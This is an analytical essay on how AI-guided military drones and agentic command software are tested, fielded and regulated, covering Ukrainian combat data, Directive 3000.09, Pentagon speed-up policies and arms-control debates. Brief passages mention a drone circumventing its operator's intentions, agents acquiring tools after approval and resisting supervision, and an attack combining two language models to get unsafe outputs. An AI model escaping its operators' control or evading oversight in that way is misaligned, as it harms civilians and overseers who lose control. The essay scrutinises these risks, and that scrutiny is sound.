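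1. The pilot flies to the area and searches for a target on the video, which includes an enlarged view.
2. The pilot identifies a target and flips a switch. The software draws a box around it.
3. In each new video frame, the software finds the object again and steers towards it. In a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline.
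4. The drone enters the jammed zone and the radio link fails. The camera and computer are on board, so the drone carries on and strikes.

The module costs between $50 and $100. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 12 seconds to cross 300 metres, and a truck travelling at 15 metres a second moves 180 metres in that time. The drone therefore has to keep tracking the truck after the link fails.

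The pilot still chooses the area, the target and the moment to lock on. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that the military decides on each mission whether to use the function. Because a person has selected the target, a drone with only this kind of guidance isn't an autonomous weapon under the definition that CSIS and the Pentagon use. But once the link is lost, nobody can call the drone off, even if a bus pulls up beside the target.

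Some developers want drones to do more without human control. The ZIR kit detects possible targets by itself from a kilometre away, and its makers are working towards a drone that searches a zone and attacks without any communication. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), an expert said that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, nobody has yet fielded a drone that carries out an entire mission by itself, though Russia's V2U comes closest.

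### What the hit rates measure

The most direct comparison comes from CSIS, which puts the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it. People in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures in interviews, but CSIS doesn't say how many flights they cover. A drone hits if it lands within a "reasonable impact radius", so one that strikes a tank where the armour is thickest probably counts. It isn't clear whether the higher figure includes drones that crashed or lost their link before the pilot could lock on.

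The improvement also depends on the pilot. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit 30 to 50% of their targets and new pilots as few as 10%, The Christian Science Monitor reported. If guidance brings everyone to 75%, the hit rate rises more than sevenfold for a new pilot at 10% but only by half for a pilot already at 50%. The same official predicted hit rates of around 80% with AI. CSIS's later figure is so close to this that some of its interviewees may have been repeating an expectation rather than reporting results.

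In 2024, before better performance data were available, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of its total. A CSIS researcher estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. Commanders could still compare drones with and without the guidance modules fairly, and with little extra effort, by fitting the modules to every second drone in a batch and recording every launch. Otherwise, the best units may get the modules first, and their skill will look like an effect of the software.

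In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a test that it and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, gave seven manufacturers in September 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Passing required two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven manufacturers passed.

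The 500-metre requirement is sensible, because that distance is beyond the reach of the portable jammers. But a drone that hits only half the time has a 50% chance of passing, so one pass is weak evidence that a manufacturer's drone is reliable. The group result is stronger evidence, because if all seven drones had a true hit rate of 50%, six or more would pass only about 6% of the time. The published test conditions don't include jamming, decoys or a vehicle that the drone should leave alone.

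The ministry also says successful strikes using AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year. The increase could come from better guidance, or from using ten times as many guided drones with the same hit rate.

### Good trials, then trouble at the front

Armies have tried the HX-2, a 12-kilogram strike drone from the Munich company Helsing, in at least five countries. Kyiv Post summarises a Bloomberg report, and Helsing (2026) published its own results in reply to that report. Militarnyi's *WELT* relays the German newspaper WELT's account of a Ukrainian document. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes a film by Ukrainian state media. *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* (Litnarovych, 2026) covers a US Army exercise.

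| Setting | Result | Whose count | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya | Hit rates at or near 100% | The maker, in Helsing | Number of flights and their conditions |
| Front-line tests in Ukraine | 25% able to launch | A German ministry presentation, in Kyiv Post | Number of launches attempted |
| Use in Ukraine | 5 hits in 14 cases | A Ukrainian document, in Militarnyi | Whether a failed launch is a case |
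| A Ukrainian brigade | About 80% of launched drones hit | Soldiers on film, in DraftIDF | Drones that never launched |
| Exercise in Lithuania, 2026 | 15 hits and 2 near misses from 17 drones | Axios, in Litnarovych | How close a hit had to be |

Several of these figures could be true together. Suppose soldiers take 100 drones to the catapult, 25 launch and 20 hit. The maker can report a hit rate of 80% by counting only the drones that launched, but the rate is 20% if all 100 are counted.

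The gap between 5 in 14 and 15 in 17 is harder to attribute to chance. If the drone were equally good in both places, a gap this large would arise less than one time in a hundred. The software may have improved in between, and Helsing's engineers attended the Lithuanian exercise. According to WELT, the misses in Ukraine came mostly from unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets, and a touch control so rigid that operators had to make risky manoeuvres, while air defences played little part. Bloomberg's sources attributed the launch failures to the catapult. Weeks of ordinary use by soldiers on a range in Germany might well have exposed the problem with the touch control.

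These results may also be very weak evidence about AI. According to the German presentation, the drones lacked the components for all three planned AI functions, including terminal guidance, while RBC-Ukraine (2026) reports that some of the components were missing. Three sources said that jamming near the front repeatedly disrupted the operators' control. If the drones lacked terminal guidance, this disruption would be expected and would give a buyer no evidence against AI guidance.

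Helsing rejects many of the findings, including the high rate of failed launches, and says the unit that tested the drone asked for over 1,000 more. The German ministry says its leadership never approved the presentation. Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026) reports that the German parliament's defence rapporteurs saw no risk to the planned purchase, so even the buyer didn't treat the front-line results as conclusive.

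Ukraine's security service stopped using another foreign drone, Anduril's Altius, in 2024. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front* reports that the drones lost communication and missed their targets, although the company says they hit many. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes an Altius falling from 2.4 kilometres in a test over Florida, so this isn't clearly a case of a drone that did well in trials and then failed in combat. According to DroneXL (2025), Anduril also sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022, and they too had problems early in the war.

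Shield AI's V-BAT did better, and Ukraine's tests of it weaken the claim that only combat can show whether a drone works. In 2024 Ukrainian forces first flew this reconnaissance aircraft on a range with seven powerful jammers running at once. After it passed, they sent it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. One mission proves little about reliability, but the range trial correctly indicated how the aircraft would perform because its organisers had copied the enemy's jamming. Testers can often reproduce a condition somewhere safer once combat has revealed it.

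Weather and decoys are harder to reproduce fully in tests. Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone* lists both among the things that could still defeat the HX-2, despite its good results in Lithuania.

### How reports get back to the engineers

According to Defence Industry Europe's *Brave1 leads testing of Ukrainian fixed-wing loitering munitions beyond 40 kilometres*, Brave1 sends manufacturers detailed comments after its trials through a secure chat in DELTA, the Ukrainian military's shared battlefield information system. The companies can change their drones before the next round. ZIR's makers also collect complaints from new pilots. Soldiers at a conference described a great deal of innovation in their front-line units, but CSET's *The Future of Drones in Ukraine* adds that it isn't always coordinated and is "far from perfect".

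Engineers also use combat video as training data. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) reports that they used more than 10,000 videos of drones intercepting Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones to build the guidance for the P1-Sun Long interceptor. Ukraine's military lets companies train models on selected data in a protected environment, according to CSIS, and engineers retrain their recognition models as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage.

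Foreign companies can get some of this experience by sending their products to the front, as happened with the V-BAT and HX-2. The European Defence Agency's *EDA will work with the first group of innovators under BraveTech EU* (2026) announces that six winners of a first round of test bootcamps will move on to experiments in a "battlefield-like environment" under a joint scheme with Ukraine. These experiments should reveal more problems than a bootcamp does, though no enemy will be trying to defeat the products.

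The maker of The Fourth Law's guidance system says that software updates take minutes to install, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning*. But the system took nearly two years to develop, and fitting a ZIR kit to a new drone model takes several weeks to a month. The available accounts don't give a typical time from a soldier's complaint to a tested correction, which is the figure that matters most for the early-fielding argument.

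Short gaps between versions also make it hard to know whether an update helped. Suppose a unit hits with 30 of 50 drones on the old version and 35 of 50 on the new one. If the update made no difference, chance would produce an improvement at least this large about one time in six. Pooling reports from many units helps if they run the same version and count hits the same way. A fault that stops three in four drones from launching is obvious without statistics, and a fast update cycle is best at correcting faults of this kind. It is much less likely to reveal that an update has made a rare and serious mistake slightly more common.

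### What combat records leave out

When a drone loses its link, it stops sending video just when engineers most need it, so they may never learn whether it hit, missed or followed the wrong vehicle. The surviving recordings therefore probably show a higher share of successes than the drones achieved. The interceptor's training videos all showed interceptions, so its training data would contain no misses unless engineers added them from another source.

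None of the hit rates above includes a separate count of strikes on the wrong target, which could be recorded as either hits or misses. Accounts of successful strikes can also be vague about what was hit. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* describes a pilot who struck "what appeared to be a Russian tank" about 20 kilometres away and says he could never have reached it without AI guidance. It is hard to confirm what a drone hit that far behind enemy lines, and units have little incentive to look for their own mistakes.

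Results also go out of date. Jajcay (2025) judged FPV drones harshly in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, after six months on an attack drone team in 2024 and 2025. Trench Art replies that he was right at the time, but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. Success rates can also fall. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* (2026) reports that the FP-1, one of Ukraine's main long-range strike drones, may be regaining effectiveness after a "long and steep decline". A buyer who relied on figures from before the decline would have expected too much.

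Opponents copy drone technology that works. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russian developers presented their own target-homing Tyuvik drones in June 2024 and announced serial production eleven months later. Opponents can also attack the drones' operators instead of trying to defeat the guidance. Ukraine had begun hunting the operators of Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, by August 2025, and the Institute's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* says this had greatly reduced the unit's effectiveness by early 2026. During such a campaign, the hit rate per launch could stay at 75% while the number of launches fell sharply.

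Another theatre would bring further surprises. The Skydio X2 failed in Ukraine partly because its buyer had relied on lessons from Iraq and Afghanistan. Ukrainian developers favour small models trained on small datasets, which are quick to retrain, but a model trained mostly on images of Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may do badly over a jungle or a harbour. A force that expects to fight elsewhere can rely more on the Ukrainian evidence about jamming and touch controls than on the evidence about target recognition.

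### Who pays while the maker learns

Testing drones in combat puts people at risk on terms that ethics committees would never approve for a medical trial. Soldiers may die if a drone they are counting on fails to launch, and a drone that follows the wrong vehicle may kill civilians who had no say in the test and no way to report the fault. The maker gets data it can use to improve the drone and sell it to other countries.

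Supporters of early fielding can answer that Ukrainians are already dying without the drone. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian expert who says that FPV attacks along highways cause 70% of injuries to Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. The data comes from one unnamed medical facility near Pokrovsk, so it is too narrow to represent the whole front, but a delay would leave people like those treated there exposed. Better guidance also means fewer launches, which matters because the enemy hunts the launch crews. Hitting 100 vehicles takes about 670 drones at a 15% hit rate and about 130 at 75%.

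Suppose guidance would save ten soldiers a month, and three more months of testing would uncover a fault that would otherwise kill five civilians. Waiting would then lead to 30 deaths and prevent five. This is a strong argument for skipping a slow test, but not a quick one. By the same arithmetic, a two-day delay for checks at the catapult would lead to less than one death, and inspecting a delivery for missing AI components would take an afternoon.

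The sum also lets one soldier saved offset one civilian killed, which many people would reject. The law of war requires attackers to take precautions to spare civilians, even when that means giving up some military advantage. Nobody has a reliable count of wrongful strikes, so in any real case the example's figure of five would be a guess, while the soldiers lost to delay are known by name. That makes it easy to underestimate the harm from fielding early.

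The argument for learning in combat is strongest for interceptors. UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* (2026) reports that a system that automates 95% of an interception has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region, with an operator still choosing the target. It intercepts uncrewed aircraft carrying explosives towards Ukrainian towns. A tracking error will usually waste an interceptor, but the same error in a drone that attacks trucks can kill civilians. Ukraine therefore has good reason to accept a less proven model in interceptors than in drones that attack trucks. Ukraine can also give a new version to one unit before the rest.

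This argument only partly applies to an army at peace, even one that, like the Pentagon, plans to choose what it buys based on combat results. Ukraine loses people during every month it spends testing, while a peacetime army would lose mainly time if it spent three months on a range with copied Russian jammers, inflatable tanks and a few civilian buses.

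## Rules for deciding when a weapon has been tested enough

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 contains the main rules for deciding whether those three months on the range were enough. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Horowitz, who worked on the revision, told reporters at the time that it only laid out requirements and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

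### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The testing rules cover autonomous weapons and also semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. For either kind:

- Engineers have to verify the hardware and software, and look for behaviour that nobody designed.
- Testers have to run realistic developmental and operational tests. The weapon must work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take practical countermeasures.
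- The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator.
- Testers have to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI in the weapon.
- The service that owns the weapon has to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules.

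After an update, testers have to check that critical safety features still work. If the update adds a new operating state, such as a new way of searching for targets, they have to test the weapon in that state too. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures now differ substantially from what the officials approved. Retraining the example drone's recogniser would add no operating state, but it could change what the drone attacks. It would lead to a new review only if someone decided that the difference was substantial.

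The exemptions from senior review are broad. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need it, and neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, even though Patriot batteries killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Hamilton's drone would probably have avoided senior review too, because its operator was supposed to approve every attack. The directive classifies a weapon by how its designers intend it to work, but the drone in Hamilton's story circumvented those intentions.

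The directive doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon system, so it may exclude targeting tools such as Maven. CSIS suggests treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon, which would bring such tools under the directive.

### Why there is no number

The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" in a weapon and to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but it gives no figure for either. The Department of Defense had originally written that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and Scharre (2023) calls the new wording a softer requirement. The new wording is also more accurate, since no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will work as expected.

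A single figure is unlikely to suit every weapon. A 1% rate of wrongful attacks might be tolerable for an interceptor over open sea but unacceptable for a drone that attacks trucks near a town. The directive therefore ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended attack. Its definition of minimising failures also rules out a weapon that simply never fires. As the Patriot calculation showed, the right threshold depends partly on what happens when a weapon does not fire.

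Reviewers can still set a figure for each weapon. Before any trials of the example drone, they could commit in writing to accepting at most five wrongful attacks in 5,000 uses, at 95% confidence. The programme would then know that it needs about 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack, or a convincing argument for counting other evidence. If reviewers wait for the results before setting the figure, they will be tempted to decide that however many trials the programme could afford were enough.

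The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, which suggests that numerical thresholds were expected eventually. Emil Michael, who asked Anthropic the missile question, now holds that post.

Outsiders can't work out the threshold from past decisions either. The Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) how its senior reviews were going or discuss particular weapons.

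### An update that is overdue

Michael told a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief reports that Senator Joni Ernst had asked whether the rules were keeping pace with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for which the Pentagon wanted $55 billion in 2027, up from $225 million. Michael's reasons were what adversaries can now do, lessons from the war with Iran, and weapons the Pentagon wants soon. His examples were autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor for Chinese hypersonic missiles. He wanted policy to recognise different levels of risk and expected it to change more often.

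Seventeen days later, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text was apparently still the latest public version in early December.

Setting tests by level of risk is sensible, since a mine-hunter should not face the same tests as a drone over a city. But Michael's examples don't show that the current testing rules are wrong, because officials could approve both weapons under them. Horowitz told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that his team had drafted the text so that it could adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask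 what changes the Pentagon was considering.

Trump's order could lead to stricter testing as well as faster approval. It sets a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing national security AI and calls for a plan that includes an AI test range. It also defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard for a learned model.

New targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon quietly approved in April and Bloomberg obtained, suggests a change of direction. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. It warns that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, but also that relying on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas.

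### Treating delay as a risk

The shift towards speed had started a year earlier, in May 2025, when Hegseth cut the office of the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation from 94 staff to 46. Congress had created the office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers and buyers would judge whether it worked. Hegseth argued in a memo that many of the office's functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons.

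Directive 3000.09 gives this office several jobs, including setting standards for realistic tests, approving the test plans of major programmes and deciding what data to collect after fielding. The services run most tests themselves, so halving the office's staff does not halve the amount of testing. The Patriot case shows that testers can find a fault without getting anyone to fix it. But with fewer independent staff, the Pentagon has fewer people who can check a service's favourable report, for example by asking how many of the flights included a decoy.

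Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 went further. It created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, including those for testing, and set a target of deploying the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not law, so the board could in principle waive its testing rules. NOTUS reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's requirements into law, which would prevent the board from waiving them. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

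Thirty days is a short time to test a model that steers a weapon. A team that started on the day of release and flew the example drone ten times a day would finish only 300 of the roughly 3,000 trials it needs. (The target makes more sense for models that draft reports in an office, which is how much of the Pentagon uses them.)

Hegseth's reason, given in a speech that month, was that military AI would be a race and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what a model does and what its users intend. His claim may well be true of office software, but for a weapon it depends on how badly the model is aligned, which the testers are trying to find out.

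The clearest statement of the new approach is a memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September. Drones had been flying over American bases in growing numbers, and Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the main rules:

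- Commanders weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.
- Anyone who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force.
- Officials grant interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
- Lawyers should finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

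Hegseth's corrected counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, told officials to record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon said in a release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, that the guidance does not change the rules for using counter-drone weapons or permit compromises to public safety.

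Much of this is reasonable. Nobody gains when two services repeat the same review, and an official who refuses a weapon rarely has to answer for the attack it might have stopped. Counting the cost of delay can even help to define "enough". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base loses one life for every month it goes without a new anti-drone gun. Twenty friendly aircraft with crews of two fly near enough each month for the gun to mistake them for drones, and a mistake would kill the crew. The table shows the worst result still compatible with clean tests, at 95% confidence:

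| Clean tests | Highest error rate per aircraft | Deaths from errors in a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 2.3 |
| 119 | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 0.8 |

After 50 clean tests, the gun could still do more harm than it prevents. After 119, using it would lead to no more deaths than going without it, even at the highest error rate compatible with the tests. At ten tests a day, the extra 69 tests take about a week. A cautious commander could use these figures to justify waiting that long, though a less cautious one could reasonably argue that the true error rate is probably well below the highest rate the tests allow.

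The decision should weigh the harm of approving a weapon too early against the harm of delaying it, but the memo makes it easier to neglect the first. An official who refuses approval has to give written reasons, while the Pentagon's release describes no such duty for one who approves. The extra paperwork gives overworked officials a reason to approve. The rule against repeated safety reviews also depends heavily on what counts as a material change, and it is hard to tell whether retraining has materially changed a model without testing it.

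### Letting competitions and combat decide

On 30 September Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The project's leaders are Owen West, director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has led the development of uncrewed systems. They promised in a 19 October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it cuts, MeriTalk reports.

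Their reasons are that spending public money requires strict choices, that commanders in the Pacific and Europe need different mixes of machines, and that a system should not be "declared ready on paper" if commanders can't use it in combat. They care more about having a force that can keep adapting than about any particular drone. The HX-2 did well in trials but had trouble at the front, which supports much of their argument.

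A competition is a good way to rank products, but the winner's score usually overstates how well it performs. Suppose five drones each have a true hit rate of 50% and each makes ten attempts. The best score of the five will average 6.8 hits, so the Pentagon would expect a 68% hit rate from a drone that hits half the time. Testers can easily correct this by flying the winner again and counting only the new attempts.

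Competitions are also too short to reveal rare, serious mistakes, and those scored on hits may not include anything the drone should leave alone. Combat does include such things, but the records often don't show what a drone struck.

The testers' independence is another concern. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that one joint task force would be responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Its testers would be close to the soldiers and could learn quickly, but they would also judge weapons that their own organisation wanted to deploy. Congress created the independent test office to avoid that conflict of interest.

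The future of the Autonomous Warfare Command is uncertain. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial capability by 1 October. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not give the command the powers Hegseth wants. West and Strasiser write that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't grant new ones.

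### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten Pentagon AI projects on 14 October. They included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and helping commanders decide. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the answers of the ten officials, one for each project:

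- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first answer may be the best news of the three, even though it sounds the worst, because every targeting system has operational risks and a team that has identified some has at least looked for them. A reviewer should probably examine the other four teams more closely.

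The answer on monitoring is harder to excuse, because if nobody monitors a recogniser after deployment, nobody will notice when its accuracy falls in the first snow. But some of the projects were at an early stage, so their officials may not have had a plan yet. Directive 3000.09 also covers only the projects that are weapons.

The GAO also looked at only ten of more than 300 projects, so finding three without a monitoring plan doesn't show that 30% of the Pentagon's AI projects lack one. Even if the GAO had picked the ten at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

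Military Times reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The working council that was meant to coordinate the plan did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to write a charter for the council and address the staffing shortage, but officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was reorganising.

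### Legal reviews and Britain's rules

Most countries have no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, but many have a duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the directive requires a similar legal review before development and another before fielding.

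Lawyers can't review an AI weapon without predicting what it will hit, because the protocol forbids attacks with weapons that can't be directed at a specific military objective. The launcher classifier had 99% precision in its test set but 8% in the search area, so it might pass a review based on the first figure and fail one based on the second. A good lawyer would ask where the test images came from. Article 36 doesn't say how much evidence is enough, and no outside body checks the reviews. States don't have to publish them, and many states aren't known to conduct them.

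Britain has joined the protocol and added rules for AI. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, requires each part of the department to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI and project teams to assess the ethical risks. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The rules cover all military AI, so a tool like Maven would have to follow them in Britain even if officials didn't class it as part of a weapon. But people still have to judge how much testing is enough, and seniority doesn't make them better at noticing gaps, such as thirty test flights that all took place in sunshine.

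### Prohibiting weapons that nobody can predict

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a firmer rule in 2021, that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, and limiting the rest by target, area, duration and situation, for instance by keeping them away from civilians.

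A force would have to show that it can predict a weapon's effects before using it, and military urgency would be no excuse. The limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate would also make prediction easier. Testers have a much better chance of covering every condition for a drone that may search five square kilometres of empty coast for an hour than for one that may roam a province all week.

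However, "sufficiently" has the same problem as the Pentagon's "sufficient confidence". A government could declare thirty clean trials sufficient and carry on. The proposal changes what happens to a weapon that fails the standard, but someone still has to set it.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the American directive an inadequate response to the risks. It and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic warned that the directive could make it easier to develop these weapons. Both organisations want a treaty, which governments have discussed at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The clinic lists the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Britain among the countries that had resisted negotiating new binding rules by 2023. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In late 2025 more than 150 states backed a General Assembly resolution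 urging progress, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. By the end of that year the experts in Geneva had a draft text but no agreement to turn it into a treaty. Their mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026.

The hardest objection to a ban seems to be that nobody could check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but a permitted drone and a prohibited one may differ only in their software. A government could show inspectors a version that waits for an operator's approval, then load another overnight. Countries that kept to the ban might then face weapons they had given up. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes the related argument that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. Even a ban on simple physical objects can weaken under threat. In 2025, five European countries bordering Russia announced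 they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

Supporters can reply that armies would be less tempted to cheat here than with most weapons, because an unpredictable drone also endangers the army that launches it. This argument holds for weapons that might hit friendly troops, but it is much weaker for a weapon that reliably avoids them and sometimes hits a civilian bus. An army under attack might accept that risk, and its opponents would struggle to prove afterwards that it had used prohibited software.

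## Planning to field a system whose behaviour remains uncertain

With no treaty to stop them, armed forces will keep fielding AI whose behaviour they can only partly predict, so they need plans to limit the harm when a prediction is wrong. The Pentagon faces this problem on a large scale with Agent Network, launched on 25 June 2026. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. Such agents are programs that receive a goal and choose their own steps towards it.

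The Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense) calls Agent Network a key element of its AI strategy in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The network's first uses will be in military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The department's AI website says the project also covers "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

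Agent Network is command software, but its advice could determine where a weapon goes. Suppose it recommends that the example drone search a stretch of coast where fishermen have parked their trucks since the missile launchers left yesterday. The drone could attack a truck even if it worked exactly as it did in testing.

Edwards reports that the department promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and human authority over targeting decisions. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. The promised testing can address those concerns only to the extent that it predicts what the agents will do in use.

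### What testers take for granted

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, start from that promise and ask how much confidence current methods could justify. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed a dozen experts. For each practice, they asked what its users assume about the system under test, and they ended up with eight assumptions in four groups:

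| Group | What testers assume | Why agents make it doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents combine actions in new ways |
| | They know what inputs the system will receive | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| | They know what the system connects to | Agents can gain tools and helpers after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
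| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Agents accumulate memories without a new software version |
| | The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Each agent works on whatever another agent has produced |
| Supervisability | A person can follow the system and intervene in time | Agents work fast, and their reasoning is hard to see |

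An invented scenario shows how sampling can fail. A system that manages forces proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the main force's screening unit an hour before the main force goes into action. A tester who sorts proposals by type would file both under "unit reassigned" and check only one. If the tester checks the maintenance unit's move, they miss a mistake that could lose a battle.

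In another scenario, a system maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one officer to the next. It also passes on its own guesses without marking them as such. Its behaviour changes as the guesses build up, but nobody has altered the software, so nothing prompts a new test.

Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken all eight assumptions, and that this undermines the inference from tested to fielded behaviour. Even if the test results are accurate and the requirement is clear, testers no longer have a good reason to think the results show that the fielded system will meet the requirement.

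This conclusion comes from comparing descriptions of tests with descriptions of agents, without any experiments. The figure of 240 shows how wide the search was, but not how badly any particular practice fails. Classified programmes may also have better methods. Still, the point about memory is hard to dispute, because a test cannot include what a system will store afterwards.

### Which conclusions apply to weapons

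The study excludes conventional machine learning, so a drone with only an image recogniser falls outside it. Fury fits the study much better because its planning model delegates to other models. A buyer of Fury should probably worry about all eight assumptions.

Some of the problems are milder for the example drone. It has only a few commands, so testers can list its actions even though they can't list everything its camera might see. Its recogniser has no memory of earlier missions and normally gives the same image the same label. Evidence about it still goes out of date, but mainly because the enemy repaints launchers or the seasons change.

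The warning about composability applies to almost any weapon. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two language models, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. The experiment was a deliberate attack on software, but the drone boats off California may have had a similar weakness in the connection between their programs.

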